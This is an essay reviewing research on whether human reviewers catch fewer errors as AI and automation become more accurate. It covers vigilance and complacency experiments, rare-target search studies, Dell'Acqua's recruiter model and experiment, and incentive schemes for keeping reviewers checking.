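Final error more than tripled as the aid's accuracy rose from 62% to 68%, then fell at 70%. Accuracy rose only because threats became more common, which also made the task harder. All five aids detected 80% of the threats and stayed silent in 60% of the safe trials. When threats were rare, a student could be right 90% of the time by never reporting one. The experiment therefore shows how people perform with the same aid in five environments, but provides little evidence about what happens when an AI improves.

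### Peaks that averages could hide

The average error rate across many studies can fall steadily as AI accuracy rises, even if errors peak at a middle accuracy within each task. Suppose a reviewer's final error rate is 10% with an 80% accurate AI, 14% with an 85% accurate one and 6% with a 92% accurate one. A study that tested only the 80% and 92% versions would report an improvement and miss the peak. If errors on other tasks peak at 75% or 90%, a line through all the results could still slope steadily downwards.

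This is a serious problem for Wickens and Dixon's synthesis, which had only 35 data points from 20 studies. Detecting a peak within a task takes at least three levels of accuracy, and if every study supplied at least one point, at most seven could have supplied three or more. Most of the evidence for the straight line must therefore come from comparing studies with different tasks and participants. The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis supplied more results, about 3.5 each on average, but much of the research in this field varies explanations and confidence displays rather than the AI's accuracy.

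A hidden peak is limited in size, however, because a reviewer who leaves correct work alone can't end up with more errors than the AI makes. If people who use an 80% accurate AI have a final error rate of 18%, a better AI could raise that rate by at most 2 percentage points. If their final error rate is 5%, it could rise by up to 15 points. The objection is therefore weak for the many tasks in which people catch few of the AI's errors.

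### Above 95% accuracy

Stories like Arbital's involve AI that is more than 95% accurate, but few experiments test such AI, partly because its errors are so rare. Schuler describes an experiment by Sanchez and colleagues in which participants faced 240 possible collisions, each lasting 15 seconds, with an aid that was 95.4% reliable. Each participant would have met about 11 errors in an hour. With a 99.9% reliable aid, only about one participant in five would have met any error at all. Researchers usually make hazards more common in the laboratory than in real life, which gives them enough data but removes the rarity that might make people careless.

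Results from less accurate systems can't simply be extended to this range. Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of the errors of a 95% accurate AI, so that one case in 1,000 goes wrong. If the reviewer stops checking when the AI reaches 99%, one case in 100 goes wrong. Ten times as many cases go wrong, but the increase is less than one percentage point, which most of these experiments could not have detected.

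In this example, complacency can raise the error rate only if the reviewer caught more than 80% of the AI's errors before the upgrade, because going from 95% to 99% accuracy removes 80% of them. The most selective group in Shaw and Nave's experiments rejected only 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers. If that group had reviewed the 95% accurate AI equally well and then accepted everything from the 99% accurate one, its error rate would have fallen from 2.9% to 1%. But a driver might catch far more than 80% of errors in which the car drifts slowly out of its lane.

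## Attention when failures are rare

A person can stop catching an AI's errors without deciding to stop checking, just as a security guard who has watched empty corridors for an hour can miss someone walking through one. A bonus for each intruder caught might persuade a guard who had switched off the monitors and was reading a magazine to turn them back on, but it would do less for a guard who was already trying to watch.

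Psychologists call the decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. One explanation is that watching for rare events is hard work and wears attention out. In simulated drives with partial automation, people watching for hazards became worse at spotting them over 40 minutes. They found the task stressful and demanding, although the car did much of the driving.

Automation complacency is a related idea from research on aircraft cockpits. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as monitoring an automated system less than one should, so that errors get through. Both experts and novices do it. Eye-tracking studies have found that people who miss an automated system's errors look less at the part of the screen that shows what the system is doing. When researchers moved that part to the centre of the screen, people still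 missed errors, apparently because they were attending to the tasks they had to do by hand.

Such a shift of attention can be sensible when a system is very reliable, so complacency is hard to distinguish from a deliberate saving of effort. In either case, final errors rise only if people's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the system's failure rate falls. The reported results of some monitoring experiments are detailed enough to check whether this happens.

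### Steady and erratic automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with malfunctions on the engine gauges. They had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant system were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

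*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The automation caught 14 and missed two at the high level, and caught nine and missed seven at the low level. People with the alternating system therefore had to catch an average of 4.5 malfunctions per ten minutes, the same average as for people with a constant system when both levels are combined. The well-known gap in detection is therefore between constant and alternating automation with the same average accuracy.

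Accuracy itself seemed to matter little. Among people whose system had constant accuracy, the share of failures detected did not differ significantly between the high and low levels, which surprised the researchers. If both groups missed the same share, the less accurate system left three and a half times as many malfunctions undetected, because it failed three and a half times as often. The more accurate system could have left more undetected only if people missed its failures at more than three and a half times the rate. That is impossible if people with the less accurate system missed more than 29% of its failures, and they probably did, since detection stayed low in the constant condition.

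The same experiment suggests that replacing an erratic system with a steadier and more accurate one could increase final errors. People with the alternating system soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, leaving fewer than 0.9 undetected every ten minutes. A system that always missed two in that time would leave more than 0.9 undetected if people overlooked over 45% of them, which is quite possible given how poorly the constant groups did. By the same logic, an AI that is excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others might keep its users more alert than one that is fairly good at everything.

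In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. People who had used a constant system noticed more malfunctions than before, but fewer than those who had used the alternating one. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after such a complete failure even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable. If so, the harm would depend on how often the system fails completely, which its average accuracy may not show.

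Complacency also depended on having other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. An editor who only checks translations may therefore be less prone to complacency than a doctor who checks an AI's notes between patients.

### Four levels of reliability

The best data for testing the condition come from *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012), which used a newer version of this kind of flight simulation. Four groups of 13 engineering students had an alarm that caught 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. A fifth group had no alarm. Every student completed three blocks, so each group faced 624 malfunctions. The table shows the number of malfunctions the alarm missed multiplied by the share of these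 that the students also missed.

| Malfunctions the alarm caught | Malfunctions the alarm missed | Share of these that students also missed | Malfunctions that neither caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 195 | 25% | 49 |
| 75% | 156 | 29% | 46 |
| 87.5% | 78 | 42% | 33 |
| 93.75% | 39 | 49% | 19 |

The students were less vigilant, on average, with better alarms. But their miss rate only doubled while the alarm's failures fell by a factor of five, so the number of undetected malfunctions fell with each improvement in the alarm. For each halving of the alarm's failures, the miss rate rose by about a third, and it would have had to double to stop undetected malfunctions from falling.

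The smallest drop, from 49 to 46, could easily be due to chance, and a study of this size can't rule out a small peak near 75%. The differences in miss rate were not statistically significant either. If students were in fact equally vigilant with every alarm, undetected malfunctions would fall even faster as the alarm improved.

The gaps narrowed with practice. Students had to find and reset every malfunction, whether or not the alarm signaled it, and by the third block the four groups did not differ significantly in how many they dealt with. The group with the worst alarm kept up by watching the gauges about as much as students with no alarm did. That group had steered best in the first block, but by the third it steered no better than the others. For these students, a more accurate alarm might mainly have saved effort, much as it does for the reviewer in Lijo's model.

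The students with the best alarm caught only half of its failures, even though they thought it failed about twice as often as it did. They guessed that it was 87% reliable, when it was 94% reliable, so overestimating the alarm does not explain why the students missed failures.

Other experiments with several levels of reliability provide less data for calculation. Merritt and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by May and colleagues in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable. This is consistent with complacency, but it doesn't show whether the miss rate rose faster than failures became rarer. Even with unreliable automation, people detected fewer failures than they did when working by hand. They were already somewhat complacent about a poor system, so their vigilance had less room to fall as the system improved.

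In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected roughly the same share of failures on each. If the displays handled equal numbers of events, the 70% reliable display failed six times as often as the 95% reliable one, so people missed about six times as many of its failures.

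This doesn't settle what happens when a whole system improves. Eye tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally among the three displays, as if they were judging them as one system. People might watch a 95% reliable display less closely when it is their only one than when it is beside two less reliable ones.

Whether people noticed a failure depended more on the kind of failure than on the reliability of the display. People overlooked the automation's misses, where it failed to report something, about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss looks the same as normal operation, so nothing draws attention to it. If an AI improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms, a larger share of its remaining failures would therefore be misses, which users are likely to overlook.

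### A single failure

Studies of very reliable systems often give each participant only one or two failures to catch. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) describes two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether people noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. When systems were more reliable, people trusted them more and monitored them less well. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring, and demanding displays impaired it further.

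Monitoring also declined as people gained experience with the system. In his dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) reports that this decline continued over time for highly reliable systems. Short experiments may therefore understate how much people miss after months with a system that almost never fails.

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes in that time, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of people caught the miss, and 67% caught the false alarm.

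A single-failure experiment measures how often people overlook a failure at one level of reliability, so it can't show whether undetected failures rise or fall as a system improves. But its result can be used to calculate how many failures people would have to catch for a less reliable system to be safer. If they overlook 66% of a near-perfect system's failures, they would have to catch more than 67% of the failures of a system that fails twice as often, and more than 93% for one that fails ten times as often. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, the students with the worst alarm caught 75%, which would be enough in the first case but not the second.

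In the near-perfect experiment, trust fell among people who noticed the failures and rose among those who didn't. People who miss an error see only a system that keeps working, so those with the most reason to become more careful have no way of knowing that they should.

### Rare targets in visual search

In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, and researchers vary how often one is present. Reviewing an AI's output is similar, with errors as the targets. If the AI is 99% accurate, 1% of cases contain a target.

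In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people are much more likely to miss targets when the targets are rare. As *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains, later research found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards that seldom occur. The effect has proved hard to reduce.

Classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, so people could miss one by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A driver watching the road is closer to the first situation, and a lawyer checking an AI's draft is closer to the second. The lawyer can take as long as necessary, but *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people who seldom find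 a target look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there and become more reluctant to report a target. They also raise fewer false alarms, so when errors are rare, reviewers are less likely to find mistakes but also less likely to wrongly change correct work.

Some of these misses are easy to prevent. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many misses happened because people responded too quickly, and miss rates fell when people could correct their answers. An undo button would help a reviewer who clicks "approve" too soon, but it wouldn't help one who never saw the error.

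Several studies have compared how people search when 50% of images contain a target and when only 2% do. At 2% there are 1/25 as many targets, so people could miss more targets in total only if they had missed fewer than 4% of them when targets were common.

The strongest hint of such a rise comes from searches for much rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, and the Association for Psychological Science summarises the results in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players of a game searched for 78 illegal items. On average, they spotted an item 92% of the time if it appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the time if it appeared in less than 0.15%. The table applies these two average detection rates to four possible frequencies.

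| How often the item appears | Share missed | Overlooked items per 100,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 160 |
| 1% | 8% | 80 |
| 0.15% | 73% | About 110 |
| 0.05% | 73% | About 37 |

Players might thus have missed more items in total of a kind that appeared in 0.15% of searches than of a kind that appeared in 1%. With even rarer items, the total falls again because there are so few to miss. This pattern matches a dangerous middle range, and it occurs at about the error rate a very good AI would have.

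The averages probably overstate the rise. Items that appeared just over 1% of the time were presumably harder to spot than the average common item, and those just under 0.15% were presumably easier than the average ultra-rare one. Either difference would bring the two middle rows closer together and could reverse their order. The rare items may also have been more or less visible than the common ones.

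The experiment also made particular kinds of target rare, not targets in general. Players had 78 items to look for, and Mitroff thinks they paid less attention to those that rarely appeared. A reviewer may do the same with kinds of AI error. Suppose an AI that fills in invoices often gets dates wrong but uses the wrong currency only once in 2,000 invoices. A clerk who has learned to check the dates may miss the wrong currency, even though the AI makes many mistakes overall. People would miss such errors at every level of AI accuracy, so these errors needn't produce a peak.

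### The car example again

If the owner of Arbital's car drives for an hour a day, the 99% accurate version makes about one error per hour of driving, and the 99.99% accurate version about one per 100 hours. The best alarm in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues failed six times an hour. Even the near-perfect automation failed twice in 40 minutes, or three times an hour. These laboratory systems, in which people overlooked so many failures, failed more often than the 99% accurate car, which is supposed to keep its owner alert.

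The 99% car therefore looks less safe than it does in the story. If its owner misses a third of its errors, as people did with the false alarm in the near-perfect experiment, about 33 errors get past the owner over 100 days. The 99.99% car makes only one error in that time, so it is safer even if its owner never pays attention.

The story works only if the car's errors are much easier to notice than those in the laboratory. Some surely are, since a malfunctioning gauge in the flight simulators reset itself after ten seconds and did no damage, whereas a driver whose car swerves towards a lorry notices and has a strong reason to act. If the owner of the 99% car misses one error in 500, the 99.99% car causes more crashes as long as its owner misses more than one in five. A miss rate that high is easy to believe given the results of the monitoring experiments.

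Other errors give no warning. A car that has failed to detect a stopped vehicle drives as smoothly as it would on an empty road, until it is almost too late. These errors resemble the misses that people overlooked most in the experiments by Foroughi and colleagues, and daily practice seems unlikely to enable the owner of the 99% car to catch nearly all of them.

### Above 99% accuracy

A percentage can be misleading at this level because it depends on what counts as one case. Onnasch and colleagues defined reliability as the share of malfunctions that the alarm caught. If each ten-second reading of each of the four gauges counted as a case, there would be 240 cases per block, and the alarms that were 68.75% and 93.75% reliable would be about 97.9% and 99.6% accurate. The weaker alarm would then seem good, though it would miss just as many malfunctions as before. The number of errors a person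 encounters per hour, or per hundred items reviewed, is therefore a better guide to their vigilance than the advertised accuracy.

Whether replacing a 99% accurate AI with a more accurate one could increase harm depends on how many errors the person reviewing its work misses now.

| New AI accuracy | Factor by which errors fall | Final errors can rise only if the reviewer now misses fewer than |
|---|---|---|
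| 99.5% | 2 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1% |

A reviewer who misses 8% of errors, as the game's players did with common items, would let through 0.8 errors per 1,000 items from a 99% accurate AI. If the reviewer stopped noticing errors altogether, one error per 1,000 items would get through with a 99.9% accurate AI, and five with a 99.5% accurate AI. Above 99% accuracy, the largest danger is therefore a modest improvement that makes people miss almost every error, rather than a huge improvement like the one in Arbital's story.

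For higher accuracy to let more errors through, attention would have to drop sharply in response to small changes in the error rate. Between 99% and 99.5% accuracy, errors go from one in 100 items to one in 200, and a reviewer might not notice the difference. In the alarm experiment, halving the failures raised the miss rate by a third. Only the results for ultra-rare items suggest a drop in attention steep enough to outweigh the reduction in errors, and those results come from comparing different items rather than the same error at different frequencies.

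Recent experiments on AI do little to fill this gap because most, including those with used cars, trick questions and diagrams, use systems that fail far more often. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* comes closer to studying silent failures. It reanalyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026) in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches alongside automation that became less reliable without warning, and estimates how far reliability had to fall before people had an even chance of reporting a failure. But noticing such a decline is different from catching an isolated error by a system whose reliability has not changed.

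A direct test would be expensive. To encounter 100 errors from a 99.9% accurate AI, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 outputs, which means 200 people reading 500 each. Planting extra errors would make the test cheaper, but errors would then no longer be rare, and the test is meant to study rare errors. A company that already reviews AI output on a large scale could avoid both problems. Before and after each upgrade, it could have a second group recheck a random sample of approved work and count the errors that the first reviewers missed.

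## Choosing to check less: the recruiter model and experiment

People also stop checking on purpose, because a check takes time and a good AI is usually right. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by Susan Athey and colleagues in which a better AI can hurt a firm if it leads employees to put in less effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) developed a similar model, in which errors peak at a middle level of AI accuracy, and tested it in an experiment with professional recruiters.

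### A recruiter who can buy certainty

In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. The AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score higher than bad ones, and this tendency is stronger when the AI is more precise. I write precision as *k* because Dell'Acqua's symbol, *a*, already stands for accuracy here. A good candidate scores below *s* with probability *s*ᵏ, and a bad candidate scores above *s* with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. When *k* is 1, the scores are unrelated to whether a candidate is good, and as *k* grows without limit, they come to separate good candidates from bad ones perfectly.

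The recruiter uses the score to work out the probability *P* that the candidate is good. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives

*P* = *s*ᵏ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵏ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹)

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, who can check the candidate at a cost *C* and learn the truth for certain. Without a check, the recruiter follows the AI and risks being wrong. Checking is worthwhile only if that risk exceeds *C*, which means *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

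Suppose *C* is 0.2 and *k* is 2, so that the AI alone is right 75% of the time. *P* then equals the score. The recruiter checks everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of candidates, and follows the AI on the other 40%. The AI is wrong about a tenth of those, so 4% of all decisions are wrong.

The same calculation works for any precision. The AI's own accuracy is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, and the final error rate is *t*ᵏ, where *t* is the score at which *P* equals *C*. In the table, *C* is still 0.2.

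| AI accuracy | Candidates checked | AI errors missed | Final error | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 4% | 1.4% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 60% | 16% | 4.0% | 0.84 |
| 82% | 39% | 24% | 4.3% | 0.88 |
| 87.5% | 26% | 30% | 3.7% | 0.91 |
| 94% | 12% | 36% | 2.2% | 0.95 |

Final error peaks when the AI is about 80% accurate. Between 65% and 82% accuracy, the AI's errors halve, but the recruiter becomes six times as likely to miss each one. Between 82% and 94%, the AI's errors fall by almost two-thirds, while the miss rate rises by only half. The miss rate never exceeds 50% in this example, so final error has to fall as the AI approaches 100% accuracy.

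The model overstates how reliable human checking is. A recruiter with a useless AI checks every candidate and never makes a mistake, so decisions are as accurate with a useless AI as with a perfect one. Dell'Acqua notes that if checks were fallible, error would still peak at intermediate AI accuracy, but a perfect AI would beat a useless one. For example, if a check costs 0.2 and is right 90% of the time, the final error rate is 10% with a useless AI, rises to about 14% when the AI is about 70% accurate, and falls back to 10% when it is about 83% accurate.

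Where the peak falls depends on the stakes, because *C* is the effort of a check relative to the value of a correct decision. If the stakes were 20 times as high, *C* would be 0.01 instead of 0.2, and the peak would come at about 93% AI accuracy, where about one decision in 1,000 would be wrong. So when mistakes are serious and checks take little effort, the dangerous range is closer to the one in Arbital's story, but the error rate at the peak is much lower.

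### Who is worse off

The last column of the table rises at every step, even where final error rises too. This is true for any *C*, because someone with better information can always do at least as well as before. Between 65% and 82% AI accuracy, the recruiter loses an extra 0.03 per candidate to errors but saves 0.10 by checking less. Someone who uses an AI to sort their own holiday photos, and who both does the checking and lives with the mistakes, therefore gains from every improvement in the AI's accuracy.

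The peak harms people who are affected by the errors but don't do the checking, such as the employer and the good candidates whom the recruiter turns down. Moving from the 65% AI to the 82% AI saves the recruiter about 510 checks per 1,000 candidates but adds about 29 wrong decisions, or one for every 18 checks saved. The recruiter still benefits, because *C* = 0.2 means that a wrong decision is only as bad for the recruiter as five checks. An employer for whom a wrong decision is worse than 18 checks would be better off with the less accurate AI.

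These recruiters know exactly how good the AI is. In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), by contrast, performance falls only when workers overestimate the AI.

### The experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, to review 44 job applications for a software engineering position. The recruiters decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications used data from an OECD survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

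Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AIs, and told them how accurate theirs was: about 75%, about 85% or more than 99%. They reviewed four applications without AI and eight with it, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which the recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

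The table adds each group's estimated difference from the group without AI to that group's average.

| AI accuracy | Decisions that followed the AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% |

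Recruiters' final error was 24.6% with the 75% AI, 25.6% with the 85% AI and 15.2% with the near-perfect one. Error was highest with the 85% AI, but only by one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (*p* = 0.52) if the 75% and 85% AIs were equally helpful. The data are compatible with the 85% AI making recruiters anywhere from about 4 points less accurate to about 2 points more accurate than the 75% AI did.

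The effect on time is much clearer, but it doesn't match the model well. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters without AI, while those with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer. If people check less as the AI improves, the recruiters without AI should have spent the longest. It seems the weaker AI made people work harder, perhaps because they had to weigh doubtful advice, rather than the better AI making them work less. The number of clicks, which shows how much of each application a recruiter opened, hardly differed between groups.

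Most of the errors recruiters made with the 85% AI came from relying on it too little. If they had accepted all its advice, they would have been wrong 15% of the time instead of 25.6%. Even recruiters who read that their AI was right in more than 99% of cases overruled it 15% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% AI were no more accurate than the AI, so their extra effort gave them almost no advantage that they could have lost by becoming complacent.

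For yes-or-no decisions, we can use the agreement rate and the final accuracy to calculate how much right and wrong advice people rejected. By this calculation, recruiters with the 85% AI rejected about half of its wrong recommendations and a fifth of its right ones, while those with the 75% AI rejected 95% of its wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones. If that is correct, recruiters were far less likely to catch an error with the better AI, and final error was almost the same with both AIs partly because recruiters with the better one also rejected right recommendations less often.

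But the 53% agreement rate behind this result is suspiciously low. If recruiters and the AI made errors independently, recruiters who ignored the 75%-accurate AI and were right 72% of the time would still have agreed with it in about 61% of cases. It is also hard to believe that people who were right only 72% of the time on their own spotted 95% of the AI's mistakes.

Dell'Acqua attributes the pattern mainly to experienced recruiters. Those who considered themselves experienced were right about 76% of the time with the 75%-accurate AI and 74% with the 85%-accurate one. Less experienced recruiters were right about 70% and 72% of the time, so the better AI seemed to help them. These gaps are also small enough to be chance.

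There is little evidence that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker AI. Their advantage over the group without AI was about 3 points in both halves of the main task, while the extra time they spent on each application fell from 12 seconds to 8.

### Doubts about the result

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that final accuracy was about the same without AI, with the 75% AI and with the 85% AI. Collins argues that recruiters relied on the better AI too little, since their final accuracy with it was 74% when the AI alone would have reached 85%, and that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

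The post also quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The results do not show that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those without AI. They were right 2 percentage points more often, although this difference too could be due to chance.

The gap between recruiters with the 75% AI and those with the 85% AI is close to statistical significance only on a different measure, which combines accuracy with confidence. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. A correct decision scored from 6 to 10, rising with confidence, and a wrong one scored from 5 to 1, falling with confidence. The average was 7.37 with the 75% AI and 7.16 with the 85% AI (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Dell'Acqua reports that the plan registered in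 advance included both this measure and plain accuracy, but Collins could not check this because the plan was under embargo.

A recruiter can score higher on this measure without making better decisions. Someone who is right three times out of four averages 7.75 if they are always extremely confident and 5.75 if they are never confident. At that accuracy, if spending longer on each application raised people's confidence by less than half a step, that could account for the whole gap between the two groups.

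Collins also objects that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI, not just different accuracy figures. One group read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the firm was "very pleased" with it. The other read that the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", and that the firm was "pleased" with it. Any of these phrases could have changed how recruiters worked, and Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect. If so, a firm could keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly. But recruiters also saw how their AI performed on eight applications, and the two AIs gave different advice, so the wording may not explain all of the difference between the groups.

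Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. No direct replication seems to have appeared. In 2026, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cited the 2022 working paper and called its results "clear and striking", which describes the results on recruiters' time much better than those on their accuracy.

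### A test with fact-checkers

A later experiment tests the step in the model that creates the peak. In the example with *C* = 0.2, if the AI gives a 79% chance that a candidate is good, the recruiter checks and is certain to be right. At 81%, the recruiter doesn't check and is right only 81% of the time. Because of this drop, a better AI, which is confident more often, can cause more errors.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for such a drop among people who judged whether statements were true or false. Participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, but the reduction in effort was too small to cancel the benefit of the more precise information.

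A graph of their accuracy against the AI's probability was convex, meaning it curved upwards towards both ends. This implies that a better AI reduces errors. For example, if an AI that always gives a 70% probability is replaced by one that gives 50% half the time and 90% the other half, a convex curve means people's average accuracy can't fall.

This prediction assumes that people respond to "90%" the same way whether they see it often or rarely. If they stopped paying attention because the AI was nearly always confident, the curve would no longer hold. Agarwal and colleagues partly tested the assumption by using the curve to predict accuracy under five arrangements for sharing the work and the AI's estimates. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. But the experiment used one AI, so it did not directly compare people who worked with AIs of different quality.

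As in the recruiter experiment, people made too little use of good advice. When the AI was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the AI in the experiment, this arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

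### Paying for vigilance

An employer harmed by workers' errors can try to give workers an incentive to check the AI's output. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this becomes harder as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Rare but expensive errors may still justify human review, but according to Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

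Suppose checking an output takes 50 cents' worth of effort and always reveals any error. The firm can't see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. If the AI errs in 10% of outputs, a check makes a difference only one time in ten, so the bonus has to be at least $5 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI errs in 1%, the bonus has to be at least $50. The firm pays this bonus on almost every output, including the 99% that the AI got right.

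The table assumes that the reviewer has no other pay and that each missed error costs the firm $1,000.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per output | Average loss a check prevents | Firm's cheaper option | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $100 | Pay for checks | 0% |
| 3% | $17 | $30 | Pay for checks | 0% |
| 2% | $25 | $20 | Accept errors | 2% |
| 1% | $50 | $10 | Accept errors | 1% |
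| 0.1% | $500 | $1 | Accept errors | 0.1% |

When the AI's error rate falls below about 2.2%, the firm stops paying for checks, and final error jumps from zero to just over 2%. It then falls as the AI improves further. Final error therefore peaks at an intermediate level of AI accuracy, even though nobody in the model is inattentive or mistaken. The firm stops because of the bonus it would have to pay for checking. The checking itself is worth the effort throughout the table, since even at a 0.1% error rate, 50 cents' worth of effort prevents an average loss of $1.

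The firm is worst off with the AI of middle accuracy. Bonuses or errors cost it $5 per output with the 90% accurate AI, $20 with the 98% accurate one and $1 with the 99.9% accurate one, so it would prefer the 90% AI to the 98% AI. Knowledge at Wharton lists preferring a less reliable AI as one response, along with delaying adoption and relying on the AI alone. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

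The paradox depends on what the firm can observe and how much it can fine reviewers. If the firm could see whether reviewers checked, it could pay them 50 cents for each check. If it could fine them $50 for each mistake they missed with the 99% accurate AI, they would check every output and never pay the fine. But firms often can't observe attention, and few workers could pay large fines or would agree to them.

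Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate *e* approaches zero. With a simple bonus for each correct output, it grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*, so it rises at least tenfold whenever errors become ten times rarer. More elaborate accuracy bonuses can slow this growth but cannot stop it.

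*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) reaches a similar result without making the AI more accurate. In its model, AI makes careless work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose a careful job costs the worker $10 in effort and always succeeds, while a careless one costs $6 and succeeds 80% of the time. The firm has to pay at least $20 per success to make care worthwhile, because care costs $4 more and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. If AI lowers the cost of the careful job to $9 and the careless one to $2, the necessary pay rises to $35.

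If each success is worth $100 and the firm has no other labour costs, careful work earned the firm $80 before AI but would earn it $65 afterwards. Careless work would earn an average of $78 if the firm pays workers just enough to cover their effort, so the firm does better to switch. The failure rate then rises from zero to 20%, and the firm, the worker and the customer may all end up worse off.

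### Rewarding checks where they matter

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in the AI's output and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and a check costs the reviewer 50 cents, a $10 bonus is enough to make checking every output worthwhile. The firm then pays an average of 50 cents per output in bonuses, however accurate the AI is, plus the cost of creating the planted errors. Reviewers must not be able to recognise planted errors without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. They tested the scheme using assumptions about how workers behave, not with real reviewers.

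Another remedy is an AI whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of its outputs, but only on handwritten forms, which reviewers can recognise and which make up a tenth of cases. Its error rate on those forms is 10%, so the firm can motivate checks with a $5 bonus on handwritten forms instead of a $50 bonus on everything. Knowledge at Wharton recommends this kind of specialisation over an AI that is equally reliable at every task.

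Bonuses can increase effort even without planted errors. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the observation that someone who finds a task tiring may sensibly follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. If a correct answer pays 6 pence and the person values the effort of working it out at a penny, they are better off following an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate, because the extra earnings they could expect from working alone wouldn't make up for the effort.

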